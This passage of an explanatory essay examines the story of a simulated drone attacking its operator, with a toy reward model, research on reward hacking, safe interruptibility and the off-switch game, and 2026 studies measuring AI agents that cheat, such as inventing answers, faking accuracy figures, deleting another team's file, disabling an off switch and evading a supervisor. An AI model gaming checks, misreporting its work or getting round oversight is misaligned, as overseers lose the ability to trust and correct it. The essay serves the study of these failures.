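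Shanahan directly disagreed with Hamilton about whether the scenario was plausible, but he gave little technical reason. He relied mostly on the military's review process, which he believed would have caught such a system. He also said that the scenario was fictional "right now", which doesn't rule it out for later systems. Hamilton called it "plausible" without giving a date. The two men may have been answering different questions, Shanahan about what the Air Force would have built and approved by 2023, and Hamilton about what a drone trained on points might do.

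Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, agreed that agents trained by reinforcement learning do surprising things, but said they rarely reach some higher understanding and then turn on their controller. More often, he said, they take their directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system". This corrects Hamilton's phrasing, in which the system "started realising" that the operator stood in its way. Scharre still called the story a good thought experiment, because he wanted people in the military to worry about what might go wrong.

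Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, first reacted to the story with "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". She was then dismayed that science-fiction fears were obscuring the context, though she was glad that officers like Hamilton worried about such scenarios. Her point about testing deserves more attention than it got. Even if the story had been true, testers would have found the dangerous flaw in a simulator, where it could hurt no one.

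Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy and had helped steer the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, said in a statement that the thought experiment showed the department was thinking through safety problems "even before a simulation, let alone a future battlefield". He said this should increase confidence in the department. The thought experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because by Hamilton's own account the idea came from outside the military, and he had told it in public as something that had happened. The episode does show that at least one senior officer took this kind of failure seriously enough to warn his colleagues about it.

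Shanahan thought the Air Force should have had Hamilton explain himself to 20 defence reporters. DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, but the Air Force sent a short statement instead.

### After the correction

Shanahan acknowledged that the retractions had come quickly but thought the damage was done. Some later coverage supports his view. On the day of the correction, an Instagram account posted a video in which the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told both steps of the story as fact. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* still has that headline, which presents the event as the Air Force's own claim. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* includes the denial but changes the single simulated test to "several simulations". A copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's summary on Readwise, a service for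 saving articles, still lacks the notice, so someone reading it there can't tell that Hamilton took anything back.

Others distrusted the correction. The blog Jabberwocking had concluded from the original story that one misplaced priority deep in the code could make an AI run wild. Its author then added an update calling the correction "very odd" but did not withdraw the conclusion. One of the interpretations in Improve the News is that "a very similar hypothetical drone attack did happen", which contradicts itself, and that the Air Force's handling of the story is grounds for suspicion.

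More careful writers reported the retraction, then considered whether such an event could happen. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, noted that Hamilton's updated comments had not ruled it out. Undark suggested that the scenario might not be far-fetched, citing Hamilton's phrase "plausible outcome" and a general remark that AI tools were growing more powerful and, to some critics, harder to control. This gives the thought experiment too much credence, because the main source for its plausibility is Hamilton, who described it in the first place.

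## Could a drone trained by reward behave as the story says?

A drone trained by reward could learn to attack its operator if its simulator made the attack possible and its reward function gave a higher total reward for attacking than for not attacking. Hamilton specified neither the simulator nor the reward function, but a toy model with invented numbers can supply both. The model can't show how often real projects would go wrong, but it shows which design choices determine whether the drone learns to attack.

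### Ten sites, ten shots and a veto

Suppose a simulated drone has ten shots and faces ten missile sites. It earns 1 point for each site it destroys, and nothing else affects its score. Before each shot at a site, the operator has a 3 in 10 chance of vetoing the attack, so vetoes block three attacks on average. The simulation also includes the operator and the communication tower, and the drone can destroy either with one shot.

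A drone that obeys earns 7 points on average. A drone that uses its first shot to kill the operator earns 9, because it has nine shots left and nobody to refuse them. Killing the operator earns no points in itself, but it raises the score because it uses one shot and prevents three refusals. If the operator refused only one site in twenty, obeying would earn 9.5 points on average, which is more than the drone would earn by attacking.

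In Hamilton's story, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator. With a penalty of 5 points, killing the operator earns 4, which is less than obeying earns. But the operator sends the veto through the tower, and shooting the tower carries no penalty, so it still earns 9.

A penalty that works in the small mission can fail in a larger one. With thirty sites and thirty shots, obeying earns 21 points on average, while shooting the operator earns 29 minus 5, or 24. The penalty can even fail with ten sites, if the drone can ask about all of them, hit the approved ones, and then return to the rest. After seven refusals, such a drone has 3 points and seven shots left. Firing one shot at the operator and six at the refused sites would gain 6 points and lose 5. Seven or more refusals happen in about one mission in a hundred, so a tester who watched fifty flights would more likely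 than not see none.

The War Zone asked why the programmers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have ruled such attacks out, for example with a geofence, a software boundary around places the drone may not strike. In the toy model, a geofence around both the operator and the tower brings the best available score back to 7. But somebody has to list everything the veto depends on, including the tower's generator and the relay aircraft overhead.

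The need for approval would not protect the operator if the simulator required it only for shots at missile sites, because the drone could then fire at the operator without approval.

### What counts as approval

The most effective repair is to award points for a hit only if the operator has approved it. An operator who is dead or whose communications tower is down can't approve a hit, so attacking the operator or the tower now earns 0 points.

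| What the drone does | Every site pays | Every site pays, 5-point penalty for the operator | Only approved sites pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shoots the operator, then nine sites | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Shoots the tower, then nine sites | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The result depends on how the programmers treat silence from the operator. If the software counts an attack as approved whenever no refusal arrives within, say, ten seconds, then killing the operator earns 9 again, because a dead operator cannot refuse. Programmers might reasonably choose that rule, for example to let the drone keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio.

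Requiring the operator's approval doesn't remove every incentive to game the reward. The three refused sites are still worth a point each if the drone can get the operator to approve them. If the operator judges by the drone's own camera, training could favour approach angles that keep a nearby school out of the picture. That would also be specification gaming, even though it wouldn't harm the operator.

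### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the flaw. They compare two reward functions, usually the one the designers wrote down and the one that captures what they wanted. J₁(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect under the first function, and J₂(π) is its total under the second. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

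J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Applying this to the drone also requires numbers for the intended values. Suppose a hit on a site the operator would approve is worth +1, and a hit on a site the operator would veto is worth −10, perhaps because civilians are close by. The obedient drone hits seven approved sites, so its score and its true value are both 7. The drone that shoots the operator hits nine sites, of which the operator would have approved 6.3 and vetoed 2.7 on average. Its score is 9, and its true value is 6.3 − 27 = −20.7, not counting the operator's death. The reward function is hackable because the drone that shoots the operator has a higher score but a lower true value than the obedient one.

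It is hard to write a simplified score that can't be hacked. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms get cleaned can raise it while lowering the true total. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. They then prove that, over the set of all policies that can choose their actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any simplified version of what a commander wants would therefore be hackable over that set.

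The test is strict, however, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under the score that counts only approved hits, a drone that hits six approved sites and stops scores 6. One that hits all seven, then shoots the operator and two refused sites, scores 7 but has a far worse true value, so this score is hackable too. But the last three shots add no points, and an obedient drone that hits only the seven approved sites also scores 7. The score would therefore not push training towards the killing. In practice, the risk depends on whether a path of rising scores leads to the bad policy, a question that Skalse and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition.

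### What the simulator has to contain

A simulator built to teach a drone to hunt missile sites would not normally allow the story to happen. The operator and the tower would each need a position on the map and a way to be destroyed, and the software would have to check that the operator was alive and the tower standing before applying a veto. None of this helps a drone learn to find missile sites. The simplest way to simulate an operator is with a random number generator that returns "no" three times in ten, which the drone cannot attack. In that simulator, the drone's average reward would not exceed 7, however long it trained.

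During training, the drone would also have to discover by chance that the vetoes depend on the operator. Suppose the map has 1,000 points to aim at and an untrained drone picks among them at random. Its ten shots would hit the operator in about 1 percent of runs, or 10,000 times in a million runs. If the operator sat in a trailer far from the missile sites, random flights might never get there. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, describes a simulated agent that learns by trial and error to walk out of its way and disable its own stop button, and notes that the discovery takes substantially longer if the button is farther away.

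If those conditions hold, the drone can learn to kill the operator without understanding what an operator is. Once it can hit missile sites reliably, a run in which a stray shot happens to kill the operator tends to end with about two more points than usual. Training therefore makes such shots more common in later runs. The finished policy may contain no representation of a person, an order or an obstacle, only a tendency to fire at certain coordinates early in the mission. The drone doesn't need to be hostile either, because the same training would teach it to shoot an inanimate object if the vetoes passed through it.

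*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment much like this one, set in a small grid that stood for a warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step. Its path led through a cell where, half the time, an interruption froze it until the run ended. A button off the direct path switched the interruption off. The researchers trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to take the detour and press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions and did not press it. The grid had no weapon and no person, but it had the same structure as the toy model, in which a small loss of reward removes a veto. The results show that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to remove a veto in this way, and that the choice of algorithm matters.

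### Teaching a drone to disregard its veto

The theory behind Rainbow's indifference comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The paper starts with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so a trip outdoors earns only 0.5 on average. Although nobody changed the task, the robot learns to stay indoors because it also learns from the interruptions.

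Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than an event in the world. When the operator intervenes, the software makes the agent follow a substitute policy, such as "hold fire". An agent is safely interruptible if, however often it is interrupted in training, it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Some algorithms already have this property. Q-learning, on which Rainbow builds, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that actually follows. In the toy model, Sarsa would count the shots that the veto turned into "hold fire", and would therefore place a lower value on leaving the operator alive. Q-learning would calculate that value as though every shot went ahead, so leaving the operator alone would be worth 10 points and shooting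 the operator 9, and the attack would only waste a shot. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, that ordinary Sarsa is not, and that a small change to Sarsa's update rule makes it safely interruptible too.

A drone's designers could get a similar result with Armstrong's earlier proposal to compensate an agent for the reward it loses when interrupted. If the drone got 1 point for holding fire at each refused site, it would earn 10 by obeying. The amount has to be right, because at 2 points per refusal the drone would gain by provoking refusals. *Enter the Matrix* uses simulation for the same purpose. When someone presses the button, the agent starts receiving simulated observations in which it is still at its post and earning reward, so it gains nothing by disabling the button.

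These methods depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after Leike and colleagues changed their code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed. The drone's programmers would face the same choice. If they record a vetoed shot as "hold fire", Q-learning ignores the veto. If they record it as "fire" and the simulator then makes the missile fail to launch, Q-learning treats the veto as part of the environment and will learn to get around it. The proof also assumes that training tries every action in every situation infinitely often, so the simulator must let some vetoed shots through, though ever more rarely. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safe, and name policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, as an unclear case.

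In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) compared four algorithms on the same warehouse grid. Q-learning and one version of Sarsa left the off switch alone. Another version of Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that keeps whichever variations of a policy earn the most reward. The two algorithms that left the switch alone ignored anything that changed their actions, so in a second grid, both took a small bonus that made most of their later moves random. By the same reasoning, a drone trained to disregard its operator's veto might also disregard damage to its own rudder.

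A third experiment by Langlois and Everitt suggests that an agent that disregards oversight can be less dangerous than one that learns to evade it. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and stopped the real run if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real run, and the supervisor caught it every time. The evolution strategy settled on a policy that received more reward by doing the job properly in the simulation and exploiting the flaw only in the real run, where the supervisor didn't detect it.

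For weapons, the most serious limit is that Orseau and Armstrong explicitly assume the reward function is correct, and the drone's is not. A safely interruptible drone leaves its operator alone, but it has still learned that all ten sites are worth hitting, and it obeys only because the veto physically stops it. If an enemy jams the link, it fires at all ten sites and scores 7 − 30 = −23 on the intended values, slightly worse than the drone that shot its operator.

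### Making the drone unsure of its objective

The off-switch game addresses that weakness by changing what the machine is built to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is programmed to maximise a person's utility but has only a probability distribution over what that utility is. The robot can act at once, which yields an unknown utility U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. The incentive to wait is

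Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. If the person always makes the right choice, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot's beliefs allow for both good and bad outcomes.

For any one site, the drone assigns a 70 percent chance to a value of +1 and a 30 percent chance to −10. Firing without asking is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 on average, and holding fire is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.7, because the operator approves only the good shots. The drone would lose that advantage by killing the operator. If an enemy jams the link and the drone can't get an answer, it holds fire, because 0 is better than −2.3.

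By contrast, the drone in Hamilton's story has no doubt about its objective, because its reward function fixes the value of every destroyed site at 1. By that measure, every refusal is a mistake, and asking for permission is worth 0.7 while acting without it is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its objective has reason to defer to a person only if that person never errs.

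Real operators make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, but a simpler model, in which the operator is wrong equally often about every site, is enough to show the effect. With the values above, asking stops being worthwhile once the operator is wrong more than about 19 percent of the time, and the drone then does best to hold fire. If the penalty for a bad hit were only 1 point instead of 10, firing without asking would be worth 0.4, and the drone would do better to bypass the operator once the operator was wrong more than 30 percent of the time. The drone's designers would have to estimate both the harm of a bad strike and the reliability of a tired operator, and an error in either estimate could give the drone a reason to bypass the operator.

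Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They acknowledge that their model covers only a single decision and assumes the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source, such as a drone with its own cameras, might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

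Later work has loosened some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who don't see everything, as is normal for an operator watching a video feed. In practice, though, a drone trained in the usual way, on a fixed reward function, has no beliefs about what its operator wants, so it would have to be built differently from the start.

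### Was Hamilton or Shanahan right?

Hamilton was right that the outcome is plausible, if that means reinforcement learning could produce it in a suitable simulator. Attacking the operator would earn the drone more reward as long as every destroyed site is rewarded, more than one veto is expected, and the drone can hit the operator. A2C's detour to the button confirms that training can produce this kind of behaviour. The attack on the tower may be the most believable part of the story, because engineers who discover an exploit often start by penalising only that exploit.

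According to the society's notice, he went further and called such outcomes likely, which was wrong. Most simple simulators would not include an operator that the drone could destroy, and rewarding only approved hits would remove the incentive to attack one. His account also shortens the process, since the drone would develop the habit over thousands of simulated runs. The engineers would have a clear warning, because the drone would average 9 points when an obedient one can't average more than 7.

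Shanahan's denial is sound as a judgement about what the Air Force would have fielded in 2023, but it is wrong as a claim about what could happen in training, as his own reasons show. He relied on the Pentagon's review process, but a review can only catch faults that can occur. He also told DefenseScoop that working through such a "what if" gives the military ideas for preventing the outcome, which would be unnecessary if the outcome were impossible.

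## Do trained agents really game their scores, in combat simulations and elsewhere?

Trained agents do game their scores, and by 2026 researchers could measure how often some of them do it, but almost all of the measurements concern AI agents that write code and handle files. Much less evidence comes from combat simulations. It includes a program that won a war game in 1981 by exploiting the rules and an AI pilot whose victory in 2020 is harder to classify. Developers of military software have published very few reports of an agent exploiting its reward.

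### EURISKO's fleets, 1981 and 1982

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote the program EURISKO to discover new rules of thumb in several fields, including number theory, chip design and Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Traveller players met in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981 to pick a national champion. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than 100 pages of rules.

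EURISKO had no neural network and did not use reinforcement learning in the modern sense, but it searched by trial and error for fleets that won. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that he started it with twenty large ships, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated to be best. The program changed the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the difference into a design rule for the next attempt. This took 1,300 hours of computing. Each morning Lenat removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He later gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory.

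EURISKO's winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents used about 20 fast, thinly armoured ships, each built around one huge gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. Three exchanges later, the count was 46 to 1.

So far this was simply good design, and the player who came second had a similar but less extreme fleet. Other features took advantage of odd rules. Most of EURISKO's ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed damage, because the game assigned hits in what Lenat called a "somewhat unrealistic" way. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that no normal weapon could hit. If EURISKO was losing, it could leave that ship in front, withdraw the rest for repairs, and restart the battle as often as it needed to. Lenat explained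 this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

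The details of the second victory are uncertain. By Lenat's later recollection, the new rules counted a fleet's agility, so EURISKO sank its own damaged ships, which brought the fleet's average agility back up. If so, it is an excellent example of specification gaming, but Lenat's memory was not always reliable. As jonoff, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out, Lenat told The New Yorker in 2009 that the 1981 ships had "absolutely no defense", although accounts from the 1980s describe heavy armour. He may have confused the two fleets. *Hobby Pages* (2025), a gaming blog, describes the 1982 fleet as fast and unarmoured, but its author could not find the list of ships.

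Whether EURISKO gamed its specification depends on whose purpose counts. The organisers presumably wanted fleets that made sense as fleets, and a laser that serves only as padding defeats that purpose. Lenat wanted to win under the rules as written, and the program did. The maker of a weapon is in the organisers' position, because it writes scoring rules that only approximate what it wants.

EURISKO also produced a clearer case, in which one of its rules gamed Lenat's own scoring system. The program rated the worth of each of its rules of thumb and raised the rating when a rule led to valuable discoveries. Johnson describes one new rule whose rating kept rising although it did nothing useful. It searched for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat eventually fixed this by putting a small part of the code in a protected layer that the rest of the program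 couldn't modify.

### Falco's head-on attacks, 2020

On August 20, 2020, in the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI agent called Falco beat an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Falco's developer, Heron Systems, had trained it by reinforcement learning through billions of simulated fights. Falco turned hard from the start and attacked while the two aircraft were still flying roughly toward each other. It had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

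Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes several ways in which the simulation favoured such attacks. Falco received the exact position and motion of both aircraft, whereas real sensors provide only estimates. The simulation had no guns, so an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide. It also left out two Air Force training rules, which forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or shooting at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on.

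The attack doesn't count as gaming just because the training rules were missing. Those rules exist to prevent collisions in practice fights and would not apply in real combat, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said that the AI exploited habits the rules had given him, but exploiting an opponent's habits is part of fighting. He also said that in combat he would love to have an autonomous system take that shot.

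The cone gives more reason for suspicion. A real shell takes time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target, but in the simulation it was enough to point the nose accurately. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that when Falco and Lockheed's agent met nose to nose, Falco did damage during the fractions of a second in which its opponent's aim slipped, and that this won Falco many of its fights. Falco was therefore especially good at pointing its nose accurately, which the simulation counted in place of hitting an aircraft with shells.

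Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, also said that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). He mentioned "peculiar behaviors" but did not identify an artifact.

Every opponent fought Falco in the same simulator, so its 213 kills don't show whether its head-on attacks were a sound tactic or exploited a weakness in the simulation. A better test would be to run the trained policy again with imperfect sensors and a gun that fires shells. If Falco still won with head-on attacks, they would be a sound tactic, but if its advantage disappeared, they probably relied on a weakness in the simulation. The accounts published after the final mention no such test. Falco won the contest as its organisers had set it up, so "specification gaming" is too strong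 a term on the available evidence.

Another strange behaviour in the trials probably came from a lack of skill. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents dropped through the "hard deck", the minimum altitude, in almost half of defensive situations. Nothing suggests that this raised their scores, and Heron worked to eliminate it before the final.

### Reward exploits in military research

Clear cases of agents gaming their scores are hard to find in published work on reinforcement learning for air combat, drones and missile guidance. Some reward functions contain a rule that looks like protection against an exploit, but it is rarely clear whether an agent had found the exploit.

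*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) is an example. It describes an unmanned aircraft that learns to chase an opponent, lock on to it and launch a missile. The reward function has five terms. One is

R = −10⁻⁴ |D|,

where |D| is the distance to the opponent, so the aircraft loses fewer points the closer it gets. Another term rewards accurate aim. A third gives points for shooting the opponent down, but only with a missile, and an aircraft that destroys its opponent by ramming gets nothing.

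Without that exception, ramming could have been an attractive strategy, because it reduces the distance to zero and destroys the opponent without requiring the aircraft to learn when to launch. But the stated purpose of the exception is to teach correct launching, not to stop an agent that had learned to ram. The designers may have anticipated ramming rather than observed it.

A drone example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, is also weak evidence, because it is an illustration rather than a reported case and the drone carries no weapon. The drone earns points for covering users on the ground, so it hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. The survey advises engineers to record the real results of a task separately from the training reward, which would expose this problem. It does, however, call reward hacking a daily practical issue for people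 who train such agents.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence of how often exploits occur. Research papers usually describe the reward function that worked in the end, and may never mention earlier versions that an agent exploited. Military projects also have reasons for secrecy, since describing a flaw could help an enemy or embarrass a supplier. Even researchers with nothing to hide seldom document such episodes formally, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including 16 new ones from the scientists involved. Similar episodes may have occurred in classified projects, but secrecy is not evidence that they did.

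### Measuring gaming in AI agents

Researchers have much better evidence about language-model agents, which receive a task in words and carry it out with tools such as a command line. Most studies of these agents look for gaming after training has ended. The agent no longer receives a reward, but it can find out what check its work must pass, and it may pass that check without doing the task.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which an agent can game its score. In one, the agent has to complete several tasks stored in separate files, but one file is empty. A script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The agent games the check if it invents an answer and doesn't report that the task was missing. In another, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last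 day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In the coding situations, one test expects a wrong answer, so a program that solves the problem correctly will fail it.

Every leading model tested gamed the check at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning settings gamed the check more often at the high setting, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them.

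Some of those situations had no honest way to pass the check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tested 13 models on data and programming jobs that an agent could complete honestly. In one job, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions did not mention and copied them in two steps. In another job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small machine-learning model and measure its accuracy. It first read the script that would check its submission. The script never opened the model file, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

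Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among the exploits where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 72 percent came with an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was efficient or that time was short. DeepSeek-R1-Zero described inventing figures as a way to produce a valid submission under time pressure.

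### The effect of reinforcement learning

Both studies link gaming to reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model always gamed more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding situations and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because developers use so many coding tasks in this kind of training. Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but was then trained mainly on worked examples. DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate was only 0.6 percent.

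These comparisons don't isolate reinforcement learning completely. Thaman's two models differ in everything their developers did after the initial training. Some of the weaker models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested could not get far enough in a task to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. The comparisons all point in the same direction, but two involve DeepSeek-V3, so they are not fully independent.

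Difficulty also matters. Thaman made harder versions of the jobs, with more data, decoys and tighter limits, but without new opportunities to cheat. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these:

| Model | Standard jobs | Harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to mean much by itself, but the pattern across models is unlikely to be chance. When Thaman linked jobs into chains, the exploit rate jumped at a length of five, the first to include a step whose result the agent could not check. Thaman attributes this to agents taking shortcuts when honest work becomes hard compared with cheating. Making cheating harder, by protecting the grading code and removing stray files, among other changes, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5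 to 0.8 percent with almost no loss of completed work.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Newer models cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

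Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Some of what the company counts as cheating is therefore closer to breaking a rule than to gaming a score.

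The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with a defined scope and counted their attempts to go outside it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model attempted to cheat some of the time. A Chinese news report gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*). In one exercise, which a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

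AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Gray Swan's results support this, because models released within months of one another differ widely. Developers can evidently train a capable model that rarely cheats, but capability alone doesn't ensure it.

Instructions alone are less reliable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest orders, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But in four models, an order not to cheat increased cheating.

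### What carries over to weapons

None of these rates can serve as an estimate for a weapon's steering policy. A language-model agent can read files, rewrite scripts and search the internet, and more than half of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark involved copying answers from stray files or faking and skipping steps. A missile's steering policy can only move the missile's fins, so it can't open the program that scores it. Its task is also much narrower, because it learns one job in a simulator that its engineers can inspect, whereas a language model that has learned to cheat can go on to cheat at jobs its developers never imagined.

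An agent with a narrow set of actions can still game its score. The Lego arm flipped its block with ordinary arm movements, EURISKO padded its ships with lasers using only the normal design options, and the toy drone used only its weapon. Each exploited the scoring rule or the simulated world, and a weapon's policy will have both during training.

Designers of weapons may also add exploitable rules because the real task is difficult. An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so it receives too few points to learn from unless designers also reward intermediate results. The cone in the AlphaDogfight simulation, which applied to every competitor, spared developers from teaching an agent when to pull the trigger, a skill for which Bell said data are "really sparse". The missile-launching aircraft earned points for closing in and aiming. These substitutes help a policy learn but also give it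 more ways to collect points without doing the job. Thaman's experiments involved no weapons, but if his explanation applies to them, the risk is greatest in the hardest tasks, such as intercepting a target that dodges, because an agent is least likely to succeed at those without gaming the score.

The results carry over most directly to planning software, which can use the same language models. Suppose an agent prepares files on possible targets, each with an estimate of civilian harm, and the software that accepts the files checks only that the estimate is a number. An agent that behaved like DeepSeek-R1-Zero would enter a plausible number without doing the analysis. AISI names military decision-making as a field in which unintended actions could have very serious consequences. How often this would happen is unknown, because these studies tested office work, coding and hacking. A military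 version of a model could also have different training and closer human review.

Cheating could also spread through teams of planning agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The agents picked up the behaviour by reading one another's work. Planning agents that share a record of their work could copy a cheat this way, but drones in a swarm could not if their policies stayed fixed after training.

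## Did an army's neural network learn the weather instead of tanks?

The story that an army's neural network learned the weather instead of tanks is probably a legend, and nobody has found evidence that it happened. In the story, researchers train a network to spot tanks in photographs and later discover that it has only learned to tell whether the sun was shining. The network labels pictures and takes no actions, so the fault would be a learned shortcut rather than specification gaming. Lecturers and textbook authors have used the story for more than thirty years as a warning about neural networks. It probably grew out of a real project in the early 1960s, whose engineers had taken a step that would have prevented the simplest form of the mistake.

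### The version of 1992

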